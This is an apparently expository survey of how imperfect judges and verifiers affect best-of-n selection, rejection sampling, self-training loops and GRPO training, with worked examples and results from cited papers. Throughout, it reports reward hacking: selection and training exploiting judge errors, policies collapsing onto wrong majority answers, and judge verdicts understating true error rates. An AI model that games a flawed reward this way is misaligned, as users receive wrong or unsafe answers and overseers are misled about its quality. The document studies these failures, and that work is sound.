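Testing these judges with two answers per question would show no difference between them, and with four answers the cautious and gullible judges would still look alike. The gullible judge's accuracy peaks at 79% when n = 12. Only 1.4% of draws are wrong answers that fool it completely, but a set of 64 draws has a 59% chance of containing at least one, and the judge always selects such an answer when it is present. At n = 256, accuracy falls to 3%.

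Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Whatever accuracy best-of-n shows up to some n, another judge could give results as close to it as we like over that range, and accuracy could then go to 0% or to 100% as n grows, depending on the judge. They also show that accuracy never falls as n grows if a higher score always means at least as high a chance of being right. The ROC curve is then *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The gullible judge breaks this condition at the very top of its score range. Even with a concave curve, we can't tell from early results whether accuracy is about to level off.

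*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the upper tails of two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. With normally distributed scores, drawing more samples can do harm if the scores of wrong answers vary widely. Suppose correct answers score 7 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Half of the correct answers score above 7, but only 16% of the wrong ones do. Above 9 the shares are equal, at 2.3%. Above 11, the share of wrong answers is about 40 times the share of correct ones. With enough samples, best-of-n therefore selects a wrong answer nearly every time, even though correct answers score higher on average.

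The paper also derives a criterion that uses only the judge's scores, with no labels, to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. It suits cases where the scores form two separate humps, one for right answers and one for wrong. It isn't designed for a judge that scores wrong answers higher on average, and a developer couldn't detect this from the scores alone.

### Stopping at the first good answer

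Rejection sampling makes better use of a given number of samples than best-of-n. With the coarse judge, rejection sampling reaches 63% at an average of 2.6 samples, while best-of-three reaches 50%. In 24% of cases none of the three answers passes, and best-of-three has to return a rejected one. When the first answer passes, the other two are unnecessary. Rejection sampling stops early on such questions and uses the saved samples on other questions. Dorner and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as best-of-n at the same average number of samples whenever the ROC curve is concave, and that both methods approach the same ceiling. Best-of-n has the practical advantages that the number of samples is fixed in advance and that they can all be drawn in parallel.

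Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems. Small Qwen and Llama models wrote the answers, and other models from the same families acted as judges, reasoning through each answer and scoring it from 0 to 10. The researchers picked a handful of questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that their smallest Qwen model had got wrong, so these were harder than usual for it. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers, estimated every judge's ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched the results. On one question, several judges gave almost identical best-of-n results up to n = 3 and then diverged.

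They also ran both methods on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the answers. Rejection sampling did better for the same average number of samples, but best-of-n caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally at small budgets and differed only at larger ones. In these runs, rejection sampling stopped after at most 25 draws, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed. Sampling often ended quickly even at the highest possible threshold, because the judge gave many answers full marks. When answers tie at the top score, the threshold can't be raised to separate them, which limits what further samples can achieve.

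The safest way for a developer to choose n is probably the method used in these experiments, which is to draw one large batch of answers for each test question, label them, and compute the accuracy of every smaller n by resampling. However, this can't detect flaws too rare to appear in the batch. If an answer that the judge overrates turns up once in 10,000 draws, a batch of 1,000 will usually miss it.

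Best-of-n also returns an answer when every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that a reward model trained on comparisons can't detect this, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. They let annotators reject all the answers, and train the reward model so that zero marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. In their experiments on film reviews, ordinary best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at n = 32 as at n = 1. Drawing small batches and returning an answer only if it cleared the threshold cut these failures by 70%, but this method leaves some users with no answer or makes them wait for a person.

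### When answers have degrees of quality

For an essay or a summary, we can think of the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Best-of-n picks the highest score, so the winner tends to have high quality and a large error in its favor. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring of four answers then scores 1.5 above the mean and the top-scoring of a hundred scores 3.5 above it, with error making up half of the lead in both cases.

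In this example the larger batch still gives a better answer, with a true lead of 1.8 rather than 0.7. The true reward keeps rising as more samples are drawn, but slowly, because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result in its analysis of best-of-n. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to grow faster than real quality at the top of the range, for example because the judge greatly overrates a few rare answers.

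*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured such a reversal in language models in 2022, using its "gold" reward model as the truth. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's usual ones. (This β is a fitted coefficient, and not the price of a KL penalty.) The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls, while the judged score keeps rising. The divergence is only about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it takes very large batches to move far along the curve. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the gold score predictable. Larger policies gained less from selection, but the gap between judged and gold scores was much the same. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the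 policy and to overoptimise it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of measurement with newer models. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used that model to supply training data for judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their new law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that tilts the policy's distribution towards high scores. This close fit is consistent with the finding that small tests can't predict large ones, because the law describes averages for one family of judges trained in one way, while the impossibility proofs concern an arbitrary judge when the developer knows only its results at small n.

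How often the decline matters in practice is a separate issue. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to models that control robots, with a verifier that predicts the reward of each candidate action and into which the experimenters introduced errors. In one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The paper singled out that group because the effect was strong there. Over all 60 cases, going from 1 to 75 candidates still helped:

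| All 60 cases | n = 1 | n = 75, faulty verifier | n = 75, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Violations | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. The average can therefore keep improving even when more samples make results worse on some tasks.

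### How large should n be?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. Let ε be the judge's typical error (the root mean square) on the policy's own answers. Let C, the *coverage*, be the average factor by which the comparison policy's answers are more likely under it than under the original policy. If the comparison policy gives only excellent answers, and one in fifty of the original policy's answers is excellent, C is 50. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants,

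shortfall ≤ C · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

The term with C shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The other term grows. An answer can be selected only if it appears in at least one of the n draws, so best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely as in a single draw. The mean squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most n times ε², and its root is at most √n · ε. For a judge with ε = 0.05, this part of the limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.5 at n = 100.

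That is a worst case, but a plausible one. A judge that overrates one answer in a hundred by 0.5 and scores all others perfectly has an ε of 0.05. A batch of 100 answers contains at least one overrated answer 63% of the time.

Balancing the two terms gives a best n that grows as (C/ε)^⅔, if we ignore the logarithm. If the judge's error falls to an eighth, the best n is about four times as large. Even at the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^⅔, while the lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee shrinks as ε. Halving the judge's error therefore lowers the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n by 37% and the lowest achievable one by 50%. But when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

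Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the minimum in general. It picks an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off. A setting separate from n limits how much more likely any one answer can become, so extra samples can't push the guarantee down. They compared the two methods with up to 8,192 samples per question. For Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on GSM8K changed as follows relative to a single answer:

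| Reward model (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest judge, taking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first, but best-of-n showed no loss with the two strongest judges. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting for each case but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

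Adam Block, one of the paper's authors, has since argued that its theory is too pessimistic about best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to measuring a judge by its squared error, because multiplying all its scores by ten greatly increases that error without changing its choices. Most reward models also learn from comparisons, so it isn't clear that an answer has a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure the judge by the share of pairs it orders wrongly, and success by win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected answer wins against an ordinary answer from the policy. The shortfall again has one part that shrinks with n and one that grows, now roughly in proportion to n times the share of wrongly ordered pairs. But if n is chosen well, no method that works from samples and scores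 can improve on best-of-n's guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

The two results differ because win rate ignores the size of a loss. A reply with dangerous medical advice counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy reply. Win rate seems the better measure for everyday chat, where the developer is trying to make small gains in preference. Expected reward and the less favourable analysis of best-of-n are more informative when rare answers can do serious harm.

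Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n still leads to reward hacking, and they offer a simpler remedy. The developer draws any number of answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M, which is the top tenth when M = 10. This amounts to rejection sampling with a threshold at the 90th percentile of the judge's scores, and extra samples only make the estimate of that percentile more accurate. The judge scores such an answer above a randomly drawn one about 95% of the time. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method.

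Neither limit is precise enough to choose n for a judge of ordinary quality. If a judge orders 80% of pairs correctly, the part of Sriraman and Block's limit that grows with n reaches 1 at about n = 5, even with its logarithm left out. No method can lose more than 1 in win rate, so the limit is uninformative beyond that point. The theory explains the shape of the curve, but the n at which it peaks has to be measured.

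An imperfect judge doesn't always have a finite best n. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) study an exactly solvable model in which answers are numbers and the judge gives the highest score to numbers near a possibly mistaken target. Suppose that the right answer is 10, the policy's guesses scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's target is 8. With a few samples, the judge's low target helps by favoring guesses closer to 10. With about 40 samples, the selected guess is close to 10, but with 1,000 it is about 8.8, which overshoots the right answer. If the judge's target were 10.5 instead, more samples would keep bringing the selected guess closer to 10.5 without passing the right answer, so no finite n would be best even though the judge would still be wrong.

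Halder and Pehlevan's selection rule also has a *temperature*. At zero it always picks the highest-scoring answer, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. Raising the temperature makes a poor judge less harmful and widens the range of judges for which more samples always help. In slides for the same work, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) give conditions that apply to any kind of answer. Selection helps if answers with higher scores tend to be better. The best n can be finite if, in addition, answers with very high or very low scores tend to be worse than those with scores near the average.

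Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions with a Llama model that answered GSM8K questions. When the judge was a general Mistral model with a simple prompt, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples. When the judge was a Qwen model trained to check each step of a solution, errors declined almost steadily, though slowly. The fitted curve implies that halving the Llama model's error rate takes about 40 times as many samples. They present these checks as qualitative support for the theory.

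### From selection to reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but it has a close connection to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the divergence gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference model, here the starting policy, r(y) is the judge's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is 1 for answers that pass a threshold and 0 for the rest, training multiplies the weight of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β). As β shrinks, the failing answers lose all their probability and the passing ones keep their proportions. This is exactly the distribution that rejection sampling produces, as Dorner and colleagues prove.

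With the lenient threshold from the start of this section, the optimal policy is right 43% of the time at β = 1 and 62.6% at β = 0.2. As β goes to zero, its accuracy approaches 63.2%, the accuracy of rejection sampling. Even a perfectly executed training run can't exceed this, because it doesn't change the proportion of right answers among those that pass.

This result requires a small but nonzero penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β at exactly zero, every policy whose answers always pass earns the same reward. These policies include one that reproduces rejection sampling and is right 63% of the time, and one that always gives the same wrong answer, if the judge accepts it. Which policy results then depends on the training procedure.

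The procedure may still favour the policy that matches rejection sampling. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward is equivalent to repeatedly drawing answers, keeping those that pass and fitting the policy to them. If each fit is exact, the cycle converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always pass. Real training only approximates this, because it works from finite batches and each update also changes the probabilities of answers outside the batch. A language model also gives every possible answer some probability, so it can approach the limit but never reach it. If the policy drifts towards a few kinds of passing answer, the values of T and F measured on the starting policy no longer describe what the judge is accepting.

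The correspondence also depends on the pass-or-fail reward. With graded scores, a shrinking β concentrates the optimal policy on whatever the judge scores highest, as best-of-n would with unlimited samples. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, while the optimum of the penalised objective, with rewards between 0 and 1, can make it up to e^(1/β) times as likely, or about 72 billion times for β = 0.04. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figure. An overrated answer that is too rare to appear in any practical batch can therefore dominate a trained policy, if training reaches it.

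## What happens when a model is trained on the samples its judge accepted?

When a judge picks a bad answer in best-of-n, one user receives it and the policy does not change. If the developer fine-tunes the policy on the accepted answers, the policy learns to imitate the bad ones as well as the good. The fine-tuned policy then writes the answers for the next round, so the judge's mistakes also change which answers it evaluates later.

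### The hardest prompts give the dirtiest data

The accuracy formula for rejection sampling also gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the judge accepts all the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, that share is

wrong share = (1 − p)F / (p + (1 − p)F)

With F = 0.05, this is about 5% when p = 0.5 and 49% when p = 0.05. The judge has the same false positive rate in both cases, but on the harder prompt there are 19 wrong answers for every correct one.

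The number of draws determines how much of this reaches the training set. In an example where half of the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05, the developer keeps one accepted answer for every prompt that has any. With two draws per prompt, 77% of the easier prompts and 19% of the harder ones get an accepted answer, and 13% of the training answers are wrong. With 16 draws, nearly all of the easier prompts and 81% of the harder ones get one. The training set is nearly twice as large, but 24% of its answers are wrong, because the extra draws mostly add answers to harder prompts.

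Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a general version of this for problems that yield an accepted answer only after many attempts. Intuitively, if a judge passes one wrong answer in twenty, we would expect a policy that can't solve the problem at all to get one pass in twenty attempts.

To test the prediction, they had an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write up to eight solutions to each math problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts an accepted solution took. Three mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from, and two language models checked 1,000 from each group.

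| Accepted solutions found to be wrong | Within 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. Since the final answers all matched the reference, most of the faults must lie in the reasoning, and solutions with such faults count as false positives only if the designer cares about sound reasoning. The two language models were told to fail unsound reasoning too, but they found only a quarter to a half as many faults as the experts. A developer who audited training data with a judge like these would badly underestimate the number of faults.

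The rise is also gentler than the formula predicts for a constant F. If 28% of the accepted solutions are wrong when half of the attempts pass, F must be about 0.22. If F were also 0.22 in the hardest group, most of the accepted solutions there would be wrong. Flawed reasoning probably reaches the right final answer less often when the problem is hard.

### Does dirtier data train a worse model?

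Rao and colleagues then trained three models on answers found with different values of n, in four rounds of 40,000 problems each. They didn't use plain fine-tuning on accepted answers. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same problem and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one, so the results apply only indirectly to rejection sampling. They also included a method of their own, PACE. It draws two answers and, if both are wrong, shows the model a failed attempt together with the reference answer and asks for a corrected solution. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

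| Model | Before | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

With more draws, accuracy was slightly lower for the Llama model and slightly higher for the Qwen models. These differences were around one point, and repeated runs of the same method varied by up to 0.8 points. When Rao and colleagues gave every Llama run the same 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% for every n. The extra false positives therefore did little measurable harm, although a benchmark that marks only final answers can't show whether a policy has learned to reason badly. Speed is a stronger reason to use fewer draws, since n = 16 took four to five times as long per problem as PACE.

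Learning answers that appear once in 16 attempts also requires a larger change to the policy, even when the answers are correct. For the Llama model, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.0071 with n = 16 and 0.0031 with n = 2.

In a harsher test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With 16 draws, the Llama model found a solution that matched a corrupted answer in 28.1% of samples, compared with 4.3% for two draws and 4.9% for PACE. But drawing fewer samples didn't protect the policy. Accuracy in the two-draw run fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth, while the 16-draw run ended at 19.1% and PACE at 20.4%. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of training pairs. That explanation seems incomplete, because the corruption had removed only 12% of this run's pairs, and two draws had worked well with clean references.

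A reference answer of "0" is also an unusual error, since most real mistakes look plausible to the model that made them. In an experiment by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong labels came from the model's own wrong answers. They reduced accuracy after reinforcement learning by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

### Repeated rounds keep the errors a judge misses

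A second round of filtering can remove errors that the first let through, but only if the judge might reject a wrong answer it accepted before. On the earlier hard prompt, with p = 0.05 and F = 0.05, a policy that learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly is right 51% of the time after one round. If the judge's errors are random, it again accepts only one in twenty of the wrong answers, so the second round raises accuracy to 95% and the third to 99.8%.

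However, a judge that overlooks a particular mistake will usually overlook it again. In that case, the policy's remaining wrong answers after the first round are all of a kind the judge accepts. The judge's false positive rate on this policy has risen from 5% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed, and accuracy stays at 51% no matter how many rounds follow.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, study this process in a system built to save money. A cheap student model answers every question, a stronger model judges the answers, and a teacher model rewrites those that the judge rejects. The student then trains on the rewritten answers. If the student is wrong at a rate q and the judge accepts a fraction F of the wrong answers, the judge detects errors at a rate q(1 − F) and misses them at a rate qF. Training acts directly only on the detected errors.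 With q = 0.4 and F = 0.3, it can bring the error rate down to 12%, at which point the judge would detect no errors. The rate can fall further only if the student's general improvement corrects some of the missed errors.

The argument was tested in a simulated classification task, with a judge that accepted every answer in one region of the inputs. Over eight rounds, the share of wrong answers reaching the user fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the estimate based on the judge's verdicts was below 5%. When the student also trained on its accepted answers, as in rejection sampling, the share ended at 30%. Some lasting error is almost built into this design, because the region that the judge can't assess never supplies corrections, so the sizes of the effects are more informative than the presence of lasting error. General learning removed about a quarter of the missed errors,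 and training on accepted answers cancelled more than half of that benefit.

With real language models, the loop never reached this stage, so the lasting error remains a prediction for them. Rajput and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, and the students got worse with every teacher. The corrections covered only the hardest questions and came in another model's style, and they eventually broke the student's output format. But the experiment does show that a judge's verdicts can greatly understate the error rate. In one run with the larger student, they implied a rate near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

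They also measured how often GPT-4o mini accepted wrong answers from students of different sizes, without any training. The rate rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a judge without reference answers, which rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and 17% of a strong model's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. So if training improves the student, a judge that was adequate in the first round may be inadequate in a later one.

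### What the judge adds from outside

A model repeatedly retrained on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. Each round uses a finite sample, so random errors accumulate and rare kinds of output disappear. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a filter changes this process for linear regression. In each round, the model generates data from its current estimate, the judge discards points too far from its own predictions, and the model fits a new estimate to the rest.

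Within one round, the judge's filtering reduces random scatter but pulls the estimate towards the judge's belief. The round helps if the reduction in scatter outweighs any bias in that belief. Over many rounds with growing sample sizes, the estimate converges to the judge's belief wherever it started, and a stricter judge only makes it converge faster.

Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 8 and the judge's estimate is 11. If each round halves the model's distance from the judge's estimate and we ignore the scatter, the model's estimates run 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and on towards 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. The model still ends up more accurate than it started, but stopping after two rounds would have been better, and only someone who knew the true value could have known when to stop. If the model had started at 10.5, every round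 would have increased its error.

Yi and colleagues ran a similar loop on a small image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a judge kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images for retraining. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator came fairly close in quality to one trained directly on those images, scoring 21.2 compared with 17.6 on a standard measure of distance from real images. With weaker judges, quality levelled off early or declined, and without a filter it deteriorated severely.

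They also retrained a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, keeping only the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Its scores improved at first and then levelled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. In both experiments, the successful filter used information the model didn't have, which was thousands of additional images in the first and the human-written summaries in the second. The summarisation experiment therefore shows that outside information helps, but it doesn't test what a biased judge would do to a language model.

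### When the policy judges itself

A model that judges its own answers has no such outside information. It can improve only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) named this advantage the *generation-verification gap* and defined it as the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. When answers are either right or wrong, the gap on one prompt equals p(1 − p)J divided by the share of answers that pass. The gap is zero if the model accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, or if its answers are always right or always wrong.

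For Qwen models of that time with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on grade-school mathematics shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, at about the same rate for every size. The models also became less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts, so the filter had probably removed some rare correct answers. On factual questions, Song and colleagues found a gap below one percentage point from the start, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer also lacks it when checking. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% unaided and had a gap of 17 points, but smaller Qwen models had almost no gap. Current models are far stronger, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but checking its own answer still doesn't help a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

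Self-judging can also introduce bias, since earlier research cited by Rajput and colleagues found that language models acting as judges can favour their own output. This bias should matter less when all the candidates come from the same policy. But if a training set mixes the policy's answers with human ones, a self-judging filter could discard the better examples.

Some methods replace the judge's opinion with a vote. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that repeated training on this reward moves all the probability onto the answer that was most common at the start, as long as it stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. Suppose the policy initially gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time and the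 right one 40% of the time. With enough votes, training reduces accuracy on this question to zero while the reward rises to its maximum. If the percentages were swapped, accuracy would rise to 100%.

In their main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the vote worked as well as an answer key, or better. Later the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, along with *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would have given. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps in one run. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, and a KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Taking more votes made the collapse come sooner. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question,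 and lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

Most rewards can be correct at first even when the majority vote is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the original experiments with this method, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The wrong answers varied so much that few matched a wrong majority answer, and the rest correctly earned no reward. This protection disappears as training concentrates the policy on its most frequent answers.

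Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the average accuracy of three models stayed flat or rose, but together they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

He and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 128 problems or fewer, but clear reward hacking with 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because the initial vote was almost always wrong, the policy settled on the wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two separate mathematics tests improved. They argue that training on so few problems changes the policy only locally. The policy diverged less from the starting model in these runs, which is consistent with that explanation.

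Self-judging also held up better where checking is much easier than solving. In the puzzle Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, which can take a long search, but checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models checked their own solutions and were trained on the verdicts. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit its own checks, but it recovered, and the true reward kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

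A small amount of outside checking may be enough to stabilise training on majority votes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted the problems instead of picking them at random. In another, a majority answer had to pass a formal proof check before it could earn a reward. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56% it reached when trained with a full answer key.

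## What do random judge errors do to reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning on accepted answers only trains the policy to imitate them, whereas GRPO also pushes it away from low-scoring answers. Correct verdicts in some groups can therefore offset mistakes in others. If the judge's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, the training signal is on average a weaker version of the correct one, and we can calculate how much weaker.

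### What the group average removes

Suppose a judge gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, with a false positive rate F and a false negative rate N. A wrong answer then earns F on average and a right one earns 1 − N. If r is the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

average judged reward = F + J × r, where J = 1 − F − N

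If the policy is right with probability p, the average reward in a large group is F + J × p. Subtracting it, as GRPO does, gives

(F + J × r) − (F + J × p) = J × (r − p)

Subtracting the group average cancels the false positive rate as a separate term, because on average it adds the same bonus to every answer. The rate now matters only through J, which multiplies the clean signal, r − p. With false positives at 20% and false negatives at 10%, J is 0.7. If half of the answers are right, the expected reward for a right answer is then 0.35 above the group average instead of 0.5, and for a wrong answer it is 0.35 below.

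*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for two real judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 problems rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

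### Why hard prompts lose more

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 with an average of q, this is √(q(1 − q)), and here q = F + J × p. With a perfect judge, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). With random errors, they differ by J/√(q(1 − q)). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the ratio of the two:

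share of the clean gap that remains = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

The share depends on the difficulty of the prompt and on the type of error, even when J is 0.7 throughout:

| Judge's errors | 5% of answers right | 50% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 36% | 70% | 45% |
| 30% false positives only | 32% | 73% | 83% |
| 30% false negatives only | 83% | 73% | 32% |

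The 36% figure comes from the large number of wrong answers on a hard prompt. Out of 100 answers, 5 are right and the judge accepts 4.5 of them on average, but it also accepts 19 of the 95 wrong ones. The judge's errors then account for about 87% of the variance in the rewards. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation shrinks the useful signal along with this noise. False negatives do much less harm here because there are few right answers to reject. On easy prompts, where most answers are right, false negatives do more harm than false positives.

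### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when these average updates accumulate over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one right way and one wrong way to answer a prompt, and the chance p of a right answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero. The last factor makes progress slow on prompts that the policy nearly always or almost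 never gets right, and a policy that never gets a prompt right cannot start learning it.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests determined whether a program was right, and the experimenters then reversed some verdicts at random. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data it solved the following shares:

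| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining policy writes longer programs, which exceed the length limit and earn no reward even when they would have been right. These false negatives lower J further.

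At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction for late training, but that prediction implies the opposite, since the error rate falls as 1/t² when there are no false negatives and only as 1/t when there are some. The standard deviation explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a judge with only false negatives preserves about 52% of the clean gap, and a judge with only false positives preserves about 23%. These runs never got beyond 21% accuracy, so they represent the early phase, in which most answers are wrong. For a policy that is already right most of the time, false negatives should be more harmful.

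### Does noise change only the speed?

In Rad and colleagues' model, training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J, and noise affects only how long it takes. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. The delay can be longer on a hard prompt: if only 36% of the clean gap remains, progress at that stage takes nearly three times as long.

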